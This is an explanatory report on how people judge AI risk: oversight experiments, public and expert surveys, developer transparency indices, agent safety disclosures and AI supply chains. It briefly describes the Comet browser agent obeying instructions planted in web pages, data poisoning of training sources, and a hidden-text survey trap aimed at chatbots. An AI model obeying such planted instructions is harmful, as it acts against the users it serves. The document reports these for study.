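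These results fit well with the apartment experiments. The pricing formula contained everything needed to find the mistake, but people had to work out that the bathrooms were the problem. The blue line and the red warning both showed people where to look. The mazes were an unusually favourable case, however, because anyone who followed the route would see the AI's mistake. A chatbot's explanation may be a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and checking it may take as long as answering the question from scratch.

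Stating uncertainty can help too. Steyvers and colleagues began some answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", regardless of the model's confidence, then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In those cases, people's trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers didn't improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and when they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is much more useful to someone who has another source, such as a doctor with the patient's notes.

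Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to wait for the AI's explanation, or face a similar obstacle, before deciding. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. They also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that competes for satisfied customers has little reason to adopt those designs.

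The hospital's vendor could apply some of this at modest cost. If each sentence of a summary linked to the note it came from, a doctor could check a suspicious statement in seconds, much as participants could follow the highlighted route. The links wouldn't reveal the missing bleeding episode, because no sentence in the summary mentions it. For that, the doctor would need something closer to the red warning, such as a notice at the top that the summary leaves out 12 older notes, one of which mentions bleeding.

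## Surveys of how the public and experts see AI risk

In those experiments, each problem had a known answer, so researchers could mark people's judgements right or wrong. Most survey questions, such as whether AI will harm society, have no known answer yet, so researchers can compare people's answers with one another but can rarely say who is correct.

### What large polls measure

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In late September 2026, 64% said so in a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share, 63%, saying AI was developing too fast in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. Both organisations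 recruit people at random instead of relying on volunteers, so these are among the better numbers available.

The match is partly coincidence, because 16% answered "not sure" in Pew's survey, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Wording can also change the result. YouGov (2026) reports that 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast in a poll in early May. Three weeks later, a similar question found 71% among Democrats but only 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents. Opinion probably didn't shift that much in three weeks. The gap between the parties varied even more, from five points in YouGov's poll to 22 in AP-NORC's four months later.

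A voter might choose "too fast" because of job losses, fake videos or the possibility of an AI takeover, without knowing how models work, so the answer is also not an estimate of risk. More specific questions help somewhat. In Pew's survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, while 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure.

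The public hasn't become less worried about AI as more people use it. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that use was rising while opinions of AI were getting worse. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people, but 48% of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

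### Whether people notice AI, and what they think can go wrong

People can't judge the risks of an AI system if they don't know it is there. In December 2022, Pew asked about 11,000 Americans to identify uses of AI in six everyday settings. Only 30% got all six right, and about half knew that email services use AI to sort spam. Gallup found in late 2024 that 99% of Americans had used at least one of six common kinds of product containing AI, such as navigation apps, in the previous week, but about two-thirds didn't realise they had used AI.

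These tests rely on a broad definition of AI. Someone who doesn't think of a weather app as AI has missed very little about the risks of chatbots. Failing to recognize AI matters much more when a system makes decisions about people, such as when a job applicant doesn't know that a program is ranking their CV. Self-reports can't show how often people fail to recognize AI. In a 2026 Pew survey, 30% said they didn't read the AI summaries above search results and 10% weren't sure, but some of the 30% may have read them without noticing.

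Li and colleagues asked people who knew they were dealing with AI what could go wrong. In August 2025 they gave each of 960 participants one of 24 short stories about a fictional chatbot called Waso. There were two stories for each of 12 kinds of failure, many of them based on real incidents. About half the participants read only how someone was using Waso, for example to find nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and wrote down something that could go wrong. The others also read about a failure, such as a recipe containing a cereal with nuts, and rated how likely it was.

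Of the answers about what could go wrong, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucinations. Participants rarely mentioned problematic data collection, malicious use, uses that the developer hadn't anticipated, or a developer's failure to explain what its system can't do. When they explained their general opinion of what AI can do, 54.8% said only positive things. One participant described AI as "non biased and fact based".

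The question probably produced part of this pattern. A person who imagines cooking for a friend with an allergy will think about nuts, not about how the developer gathered training data. People can also know about a failure without mentioning it, so a checklist of failures would probably have revealed more awareness. Li and colleagues accept that casting participants as Waso's users may have discouraged them from thinking about misuse. But people who didn't use AI mentioned data collection more often than AI users did, so the question can't be the whole explanation.

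Li and colleagues classed the nut recipe as a failure of common sense, along with a story in which Waso claims that no African country begins with K. Participants associated the recipe with bodily injury, but the trivia mistake mainly with wasted time and false beliefs. A warning that "AI can make reasoning errors" would cover both mistakes without indicating which one is dangerous.

Participants thought most of the failures were likely. In an earlier study by Jan Tolsdorf and colleagues, which used a list of risks instead of stories, people considered most of the risks unlikely. Li and colleagues think realistic stories produce more realistic answers. They may be right, but a vivid story can also make an event seem more common than it is, and neither study compared people's answers with how often the failures happen.

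The sample is another reason for caution. Li and colleagues recruited volunteers through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and 85% of them had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that year. If frequent users overlook problems with data collection, the figures are weak evidence about people who avoid AI. Paid volunteers may also have chatbots write their answers. To catch this, the researchers ended each open question with an instruction to mention "Nexis", a made-up product, in tiny white text that people couldn't see but a chatbot would read if someone pasted the question in.

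### Rating risks by dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists were studying disagreements about dangerous technologies long before chatbots existed. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their spouses, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and whether it could kill many people at once. This became known as the *psychometric* approach because it measures perceived risk with rating scales.

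Many of the characteristics were correlated, and two dimensions captured most of the differences among the risks. One is *dread*, which is high for risks that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is *unfamiliarity*, which is high for risks that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both, and AI seems likely to as well, at least among people who take talk of an AI takeover seriously.

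These dimensions help explain why experts and laypeople can disagree without either being ignorant. In a follow-up study, League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while a small group of risk specialists ranked it 20th. The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year. League members also thought nuclear power caused very few deaths in an average year, but they worried about a disastrous year.

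Psychometric studies have repeatedly found that people who consider a technology risky also tend to consider it less useful. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes this inverse relation as common across many technologies. This is odd because risk and benefit often go together in the real world. For example, people take dangerous medicines because they expect them to help. In later experiments by Slovic and others, people who read about a technology's benefits lowered their estimates of its risks, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. Many people apparently judge both risk and benefit from a general feeling for or against a technology.

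The German data in the 2024 paper fit this explanation. About 1,100 people rated statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Across 71 statements, perceived risk and perceived benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people saw each development. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference. The percentage is so high partly because averaging over many respondents removes most individual differences. But if answers about risk partly reflect whether people like AI, a rise in perceived risk doesn't necessarily mean people have discovered a new danger.

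### Comparing experts with the public

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues put the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts and compared their answers with those of the 1,100 Germans. Each person rated 15 random statements on six-point scales, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. A negative likelihood means that people leaned towards thinking the statement won't come true. The table shows the average ratings for all the statements together and for five individual ones.

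| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood (experts / public) | Risk (experts / public) | Benefit (experts / public) | Value (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average of all 71* | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | 15 / −5 | −4 / −20 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 | −51 / −46 |
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 55 / 22 | 50 / 4 |
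| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 | 3 / −34 |
| divides society | 44 / 42 | 58 / 47 | −53 / −23 | −78 / −40 |

On average, the experts rated the statements as more likely to come true, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The differences are fairly small. One step on the original six-point scale equals 40 points, so the gap in average risk is less than half a step. The two groups also ranked the statements similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about some social harms, such as a divided society.

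The researchers also estimated how much weight each group gives to risk and benefit when judging AI's overall value. Rounded, the formulas are:

- Experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

When experts judge the value of AI, benefit counts about three times as much as risk, compared with about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues present this as a second disagreement, besides the different ratings of risk and benefit, but it makes very little difference to the average score. Putting the public's average risk of 35 and benefit of −5 into the experts' formula gives about −20, the same as the public's own score, because the experts' formula also starts from a lower baseline. The public is more negative about AI almost entirely because it sees more risk and less benefit. The difference in weights may matter more for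 how opinions change, since a rise in perceived risk goes with a larger fall in perceived value for the public than for the experts.

More than half of the "experts" described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, not as experts. The researchers invited about 450 people, many from their own networks, and most of those who took part worked in Germany. The expert sample was mostly men, with a median age of about 37, whereas the public sample had slightly more women than men and a median age of 51. The main comparison didn't adjust for age or sex, so some of the gap may be due to those differences rather than expertise.

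Results for single statements are rougher still. Only about 25 experts rated each one, and an average from so few people could easily be off by 25 points. People also answered quickly. The median participant finished the whole survey, including some 75 ratings of brief hypothetical statements, in less than ten minutes. The public gave the destruction of humanity a value of only −43 on a scale that goes down to −100, which suggests that some people were clicking without much thought or didn't take the statement seriously. (The paper's text describes the public as more negative than the experts about this statement, but its own table shows the opposite.)

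### How far experts disagree with one another

Averages can hide disagreement among experts. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 56% of about 1,000 American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the figure was 63% among male experts and 36% among female experts. Both the men and the women had professional knowledge of AI, so knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

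Experts are even further apart on extreme outcomes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A decade earlier, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had found that experts on average put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome from superintelligence at about one in three. Brauner and colleagues describe this as a third of the experts expecting a bad outcome, but the average would be the same if every expert gave a one-in-three chance and none thought a bad outcome the most likely result.

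Experts' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. Both forecasts were made before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so the dates are probably too late. The 69-year gap is still a good reason not to treat a single number from an expert survey as a measurement of risk.

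Specialists can disagree about more ordinary failures too. Li and colleagues had four responsible-AI experts check each of their 24 stories. For three stories, at least two experts disagreed with the researchers about what kind of failure the story showed, even after reading the explanation. If specialists can't agree on how to classify a failure, a survey that counts laypeople as unaware of it is partly measuring whether they use the researchers' categories.

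### Does knowing more make people less worried?

Many scientists long assumed that people fear new technologies because they don't understand them, so teaching them more would reduce the fear. This is called the *knowledge deficit* model. Brauner and colleagues' results look consistent with it, since the experts saw less risk. Brauner and colleagues also mention research by Keeley Crockett and colleagues in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did.

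Studies differ on how knowledge of AI relates to people's views of its risks. According to Brauner and colleagues, Lee and others found in 2024 that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI, as did people with more education or more interest in politics. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Said and others as showing that people who know more about AI tend to underestimate its risks.

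These results may not conflict, because there are different kinds of knowledge about AI. Someone can know how to get good answers from a chatbot, how a model learns, or which lawsuits its developer is facing. People gain the first kind by using AI and benefiting from it, and the inverse relation suggests that people who see more benefit will report less risk. The third kind is mostly bad news. Lee and colleagues' results fit this account. Li and colleagues note that in that study, people who had used ChatGPT tended to recognise its benefits, while those who knew more about it perceived greater risks.

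Cause and effect are also unclear. People may learn about AI because they already like it or because they are already worried about it. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations from an effect of knowledge on their views. A better study would teach a randomly chosen half of the participants how models work and see whether their views changed.

Many surveys ask people how much they know about AI. These ratings probably reflect confidence as much as knowledge, since people overrate their understanding even of zippers. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 45% of Americans felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier, although more people were using AI by then. Perhaps their knowledge hadn't grown, or perhaps trying the technology had taught some of them how little they knew.

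To show that people underestimate a risk, researchers need to know how large it is. They can measure a particular chatbot's error rate on a particular kind of question, so they could ask people to guess the rate and compare the guesses with test results. But nobody knows the chance that AI will divide society or escape human control. A study can show that knowledgeable people worry less about these risks, but not that they judge them more accurately.

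### Misunderstandings, values and interests

The German ratings show that gaps between experts and the public do not all have the same explanation. The academics and the public disagree strongly about whether AI will escape human control or destroy humanity. This is a dispute about facts, so in principle one side is wrong. But specialists also disagree with each other about it, and many of those Grace and colleagues surveyed were far less dismissive than the German academics. The evidence therefore does not support officials telling the public that its fears are a misunderstanding.

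Self-driving cars are a more likely case of misunderstanding. The public and experts both expect them, but the public sees much more risk. Crash statistics for particular vehicles on particular roads can settle much of that disagreement, and either side may turn out to be wrong. They wouldn't settle all of it, because many people accept a risk more readily when they are driving, and that preference isn't a mistake about the number of crashes.

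The experts and the public both think AI will probably destroy many jobs, and they rate the risk almost equally, but the experts consider this slightly positive overall and the public considers it clearly bad. More information about AI is unlikely to close that gap, since the two groups already roughly agree about the facts. The experts may care more about what society gains from automation, or they may have less to lose. When Brauner and colleagues asked about AI threatening "my professional future", the experts' average risk rating was −13 and the public's was 15. In Pew's 2025 comparison, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

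Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans about AI that gives legal advice or settles disputes. They distinguish two stages of managing a risk. Assessors first identify the risks and estimate their size, and then someone decides how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits. The researchers argue that this decision is not neutral, and that European rules leave much of it to companies with an interest in the outcome, without requiring them to consult the people affected.

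The argument is strongest for the second stage, because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a special right to decide what other people should put up with. Laypeople can also contribute to the first stage, because they may know about consequences that engineers have never experienced. But some beliefs are false, such as the belief that a chatbot looks up every statute it cites, and they need correcting no matter how many people hold them.

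Giving both groups the same figures and asking again can show which kind of gap exists. The invented hospital, for example, could tell its doctors and patients that the summarising assistant makes a dangerous omission in one in 1,000 summaries, compared with one in 800 for doctors writing by hand. If the patients' objections fade, they had probably overestimated the error rate. If they still object because nobody asked their permission to use the assistant, more information about its accuracy won't help, and the hospital will have to decide whether to let them opt out.

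## What developers disclose about their models

The invented hospital can count its own assistant's mistakes, but it has to rely mostly on what the developer publishes to learn how the underlying model was trained and tested. Two research projects track what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that train models, and the AI Agent Index covers publicly available AI agents.

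### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index that began in 2023, and was still the latest in early December 2026. It consists of 100 questions, called indicators, about a company and its flagship model. Each satisfactory answer earns one point.

Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company deals with misuse.

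The index gives no points for vague answers. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, lists Google's answers about Gemini 2.5 alongside the scores. Google lost the point for how it acquires data partly because it wrote "for example", which left unclear whether its list was complete. It received a point for naming the model families it used to generate artificial training data. On the size of the training data, Google wrote, "We do not disclose this", although a rough figure would have received the point.

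A company can also earn some points by admitting that it doesn't have a piece of information. For instance, if only its cloud provider has the energy figures, the company can say so and name the provider. This helps outsiders distinguish information a company is withholding from information it never had, but it means a company can earn some points without publishing the information itself.

For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to write reports about themselves. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers used public sources to write reports on six more companies. Two people then scored every indicator separately and discussed any disagreements. Companies could respond to their first scores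 with corrections or new information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Companies that write their own reports can include information they have never published, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company puts into the index. Companies that decline to write one are probably also more secretive.

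### The 2025 scores

The 13 companies averaged 40.7 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, with 72, and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 (down from 60 in 2024), Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points, although all three let anyone download their flagship models' weights. The weights don't come with a list of the training data or the results of the companies' safety tests.

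The table shows the average share of points that companies earned on some of the main subjects.

| Subject | Average | Example of what the index asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Its size and mix of languages |
| Usage | 25% | How much people use the model |
| Computing power | 26% | Energy used in the final training run |
| Impact | 29% | The five largest government contracts |
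| Acquisition of data | 31% | The main sources of licensed data |
| Risks | 32% | Results of risk tests before release |
| Acceptable use | 69% | Which uses the company forbids |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% | Defences against attacks |

Companies disclose much more about the rules for using their models than about how people use them. They also disclose more about their models' abilities than about the dangers. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

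Even the ability tests are hard to interpret. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and questions that others would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well by reproducing answers from its training data, so a buyer can't tell how well a high-scoring model would do on new work.

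Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. The four of them (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers, and 22.5 for Meta and Midjourney, which the index classes as consumer companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. Writing their own reports probably helped all four business-focused companies, but Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote theirs and averaged only 36. The pattern rests on very few companies, though, and Amazon scored lower than Google. If this explanation is right, chatbot users, patients and others with the least bargaining power also get the least information.

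### How much of the fall is real

The average fell by 17 points, from 58 in 2024, but much of the drop comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 companies, and five of them were missing a year later. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5 points. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by five or six points, from about 55 to 49, which is roughly a third of the overall drop.

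The researchers also changed the indicators. Of the 100, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. Several became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

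All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers wrote the first versions for Anthropic and Mistral. Among the other seven, the average fell by less than two points, because large gains by IBM and Writer almost offset losses at the remaining five. But leaving out Mistral probably understates the decline, because its score fell from 55 to 18 and it had switched from a flagship model with public weights to one without.

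The evidence of growing secrecy is stronger for particular companies. IBM and Meta were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later, and a stricter test alone can't explain that change. Meta also published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Some companies gave less information in answer to similar questions. AI21 Labs said it trained its 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider, and Meta named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Wan and colleagues chose these cases as examples, so the cases don't show how common such changes were.

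The companies picked their flagship models in May 2025 and have since released newer ones. New disclosure laws in Europe and California may also have changed what they publish, so the scores are a poor guide to any one company's current practice.

### System cards

Developers publish much of their information about risk in *system cards* or *model cards*, which describe a model and the tests its developer ran on it. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, for example, covers invented facts, fairness, cyberattacks and attempts to get around the system's rules. These cards are often the most detailed public evidence about a new model, but the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides how much to report.

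The developer can also decide when to publish. In April 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to the US government and at international summits. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the following week that Google had published a card, three weeks after the public could first use the model. One expert on AI governance called the card "meager". People who had to decide whether to use the model during those three weeks had no card to consult.

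### What makers of agents publish about safety testing

A model's system card may reveal little about an agent built on that model, because the agent's software adds tools, memory and permission to act. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, testing and social impact, making 240 entries across the 30 agents. They found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the entries on other subjects.

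The makers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. There were published capability scores for nine agents. Staufer and colleagues call this imbalance a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad safety principles but only selected evidence for judging the risk.

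Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, shows why it matters to test an agent separately from its underlying model. Comet carries out a user's task without stopping for approval. In 2025 security researchers found that it could treat instructions planted in a web page as commands. Someone who tested only the underlying model in a chat window could easily have missed this. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

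The index leaves out what developers publish about the underlying models, so an agent whose entry has many blanks may run on a model that its developer tested thoroughly. The researchers also relied on public documents and letters to companies instead of testing the agents, so a blank doesn't show that a company ran no tests. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

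### Why developers withhold information

Anthropic told the transparency index that it withheld information for 27 indicators because the information was proprietary and withholding it protected the company's competitive advantages. Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 30 indicators, and sometimes gave more specific reasons.

Competition is a believable reason for keeping a model's design secret, since a rival could copy it. Google also says that the amount of computing power used in training, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. This is less convincing for a single total, because the research group Epoch AI already publishes estimates for many models and large competitors can presumably make their own. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) argues that companies already track this number and should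 have to publish it. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company wants to be "extremely transparent". Publishing the number would help outsiders follow the pace of AI development, but the hospital would learn almost nothing from it about its assistant.

Competition is a much worse reason for withholding safety test results. A bad result could cost a company sales, but only because customers would want to know about it.

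Google's main reason for not listing its training data is security. An attacker who knows which websites a developer uses could plant harmful material on them, a technique called data poisoning. Publishing a detailed list of sources would create this danger, but Google also withheld the proportion of French text, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use that. Google and Anthropic both earned the point for disclosing how they protect their weights from theft, so the two companies evidently don't consider it too dangerous to describe even their security measures in general terms.

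Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, although litigation is not among the reasons they report from Google. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Secrecy for fear of being sued makes sense for a company but is bad for the public, because it may keep people with valid claims from discovering them. A company that tests its model for risks and publishes the faults also gives future plaintiffs evidence, which a company can avoid by never testing. Requiring every company to run and report the same tests would remove some of that advantage.

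IBM earned every point for disclosing what goes into its model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), it was also the only company that gave outsiders, such as auditors, access to its training data. This weakens the claim that companies can't be this open, but IBM may have had less to lose. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, far less than the leading companies spend, and it advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy. OpenAI or Google could reasonably say that full disclosure would hurt them more. That argument doesn't explain why xAI earned no points on risks. Confidential disclosure to an auditor would ease many of the competition and security concerns, though companies have insisted on redactions in outside assessments too.

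### What a high score does not guarantee

Neither index establishes whether the disclosures are true. For example, the scorers didn't audit IBM's accounts to confirm the $10 million. The Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say did not affect the results. The companies' answers and the reasons for each score are public, so readers can at least check the scoring. Journalists and former employees can also challenge a specific public statement more easily than silence.

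An accurate disclosure may still not help its reader. IBM's published risk results include scores of 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaks of personal information, where higher is better. A specialist can look up the test, but few hospital managers would know whether 0.81 is good enough, or how often a model with that score would reveal a patient's details.

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recommends asking who a disclosure is for and what decision it should inform. (Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.) The paper discusses Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which is meant for governments, security teams and other developers. One case in the report is a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. These readers can use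 such cases to look for similar activity, but the report can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

The total score is also a poor measure of danger, because a company could score 100 by fully describing a dangerous model. Each indicator is worth one point, so disclosing how much water a company used in training counts as much as disclosing its risk tests. Google scored higher than OpenAI overall, 41 to 35, but OpenAI earned three of the five points for risks and Google only one. OpenAI also earned four of the five points for safeguards built into the model, compared with Google's two.

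The most important number for the hospital is how often its assistant leaves out something a surgeon needs to know. None of the 100 indicators covers this, and the developer probably couldn't supply the number because it also depends on the vendor's software.

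## Who built the system, and what it depends on

The developer made only one part of the hospital's assistant. The assistant's summaries come from an AI supply chain, the sequence of data, models, software and services from different parties that produces them. An outsider needs to know what is in that chain to judge the product, but each party tends to pass on less than it knows.

### From the training data to the doctor's screen

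Suppose the hospital's vendor switches to an open model to save money, adapts it to medical notes, and runs it on rented computers.

An AI model depends first on the people who wrote the text it learned from. Whoever collects their writing into a dataset may not record where it came from or whether the writers agreed. The Books3 dataset, for example, contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under a licence that allows almost any reuse. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude and Meta's LLaMA among the models trained on it.

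The developer of the base model uses the data to set the model's weights, and nobody can recover a list of sources from those weights. The vendor then *fine-tunes* the model, or trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as summaries written by doctors. This changes the weights, so the original developer's safety tests were run on a slightly different model from the one the vendor sells. The vendor may test the new version only on how well it summarises.

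Software libraries load the model and prepare the patient's notes for it. If a library's default setting cuts off the oldest notes when a record is too long, the hospital may never find out. A cloud company runs the model and may store its weights less precisely to save money, which can change some answers. The vendor may know only the name of the cloud service it pays for.

Information also gets lost on its way back to developers. A doctor who notices that a bleeding episode is missing may tell the hospital's IT department, but the report is unlikely to reach the people who trained the base model.

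### Why no single party sees the whole

The problem of many hands usually concerns people inside one organisation. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI products now depend on many organisations, each keeping control of its own part. A company in the chain may not know that some of the others exist, and may understand little even about those one or two steps away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon".

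A complete list of suppliers would help, but the suppliers involved can change from one use to the next. In one example, a service that detects a face in a video passes the image to a separate service that identifies the person, and the result may trigger a third system that raises an alert. If there is no face in the video, the other two systems are not used. Testing each part separately isn't enough either, because the companies may have tested for different threats, and a statistical guarantee for one part may not hold once it is connected to another.

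*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the user. A supplier may keep it confidential, may not realise that it has created a risk, or may have made a part that becomes risky only in combination with someone else's. A contract can require a supplier to disclose the risks it knows about, but not those it hasn't recognised. Risky combinations are hard to find without testing the assembled product, which the vendor can do before a sale and the hospital can do in a trial.

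In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the chain from outside. They started with 36 major model providers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. Their map contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that rarely appear. It helps show who supplies and finances the large AI companies. But Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is best around the large providers. A small medical vendor will be on the map only if someone has written about it online, so the map is probably least complete at the end of the chain closest to patients.

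### Family trees of open models

Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked, hosts most of the world's open models and lets developers state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these statements to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models on the site. In one tree, a model from IBM has 146 descendants over five generations. Anyone who uses a model from the last generation relies on the work of several people they have probably never heard of.

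Derived models tend to have less documentation than the models they were built from. About 67% of models had a model card, and most of those without one had no known parents or children. When a parent and its child both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long on average. About 30% of derived models had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The developer of a derived model can reasonably refer readers to the original card for details, so a short card isn't always a bad sign, but the original card can't describe what the new developer changed.

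Intermediaries have also become more important. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, where several of the researchers work. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 9.6%. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

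Licences are a good test of whether information reaches later users, because many require people to pass the terms on. Some also concern safety directly. For example, licences written specifically for AI models may forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making.

Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of a model and another model derived from it, and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, often from a restrictive one to a more permissive one. Licence restrictions are lost much more often when someone builds a model into an application. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Applications kept the model's AI-specific licence only 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, 314 had licences that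 omitted its restrictions. A hospital that found one of these applications would see no sign that the model's developer had forbidden certain uses.

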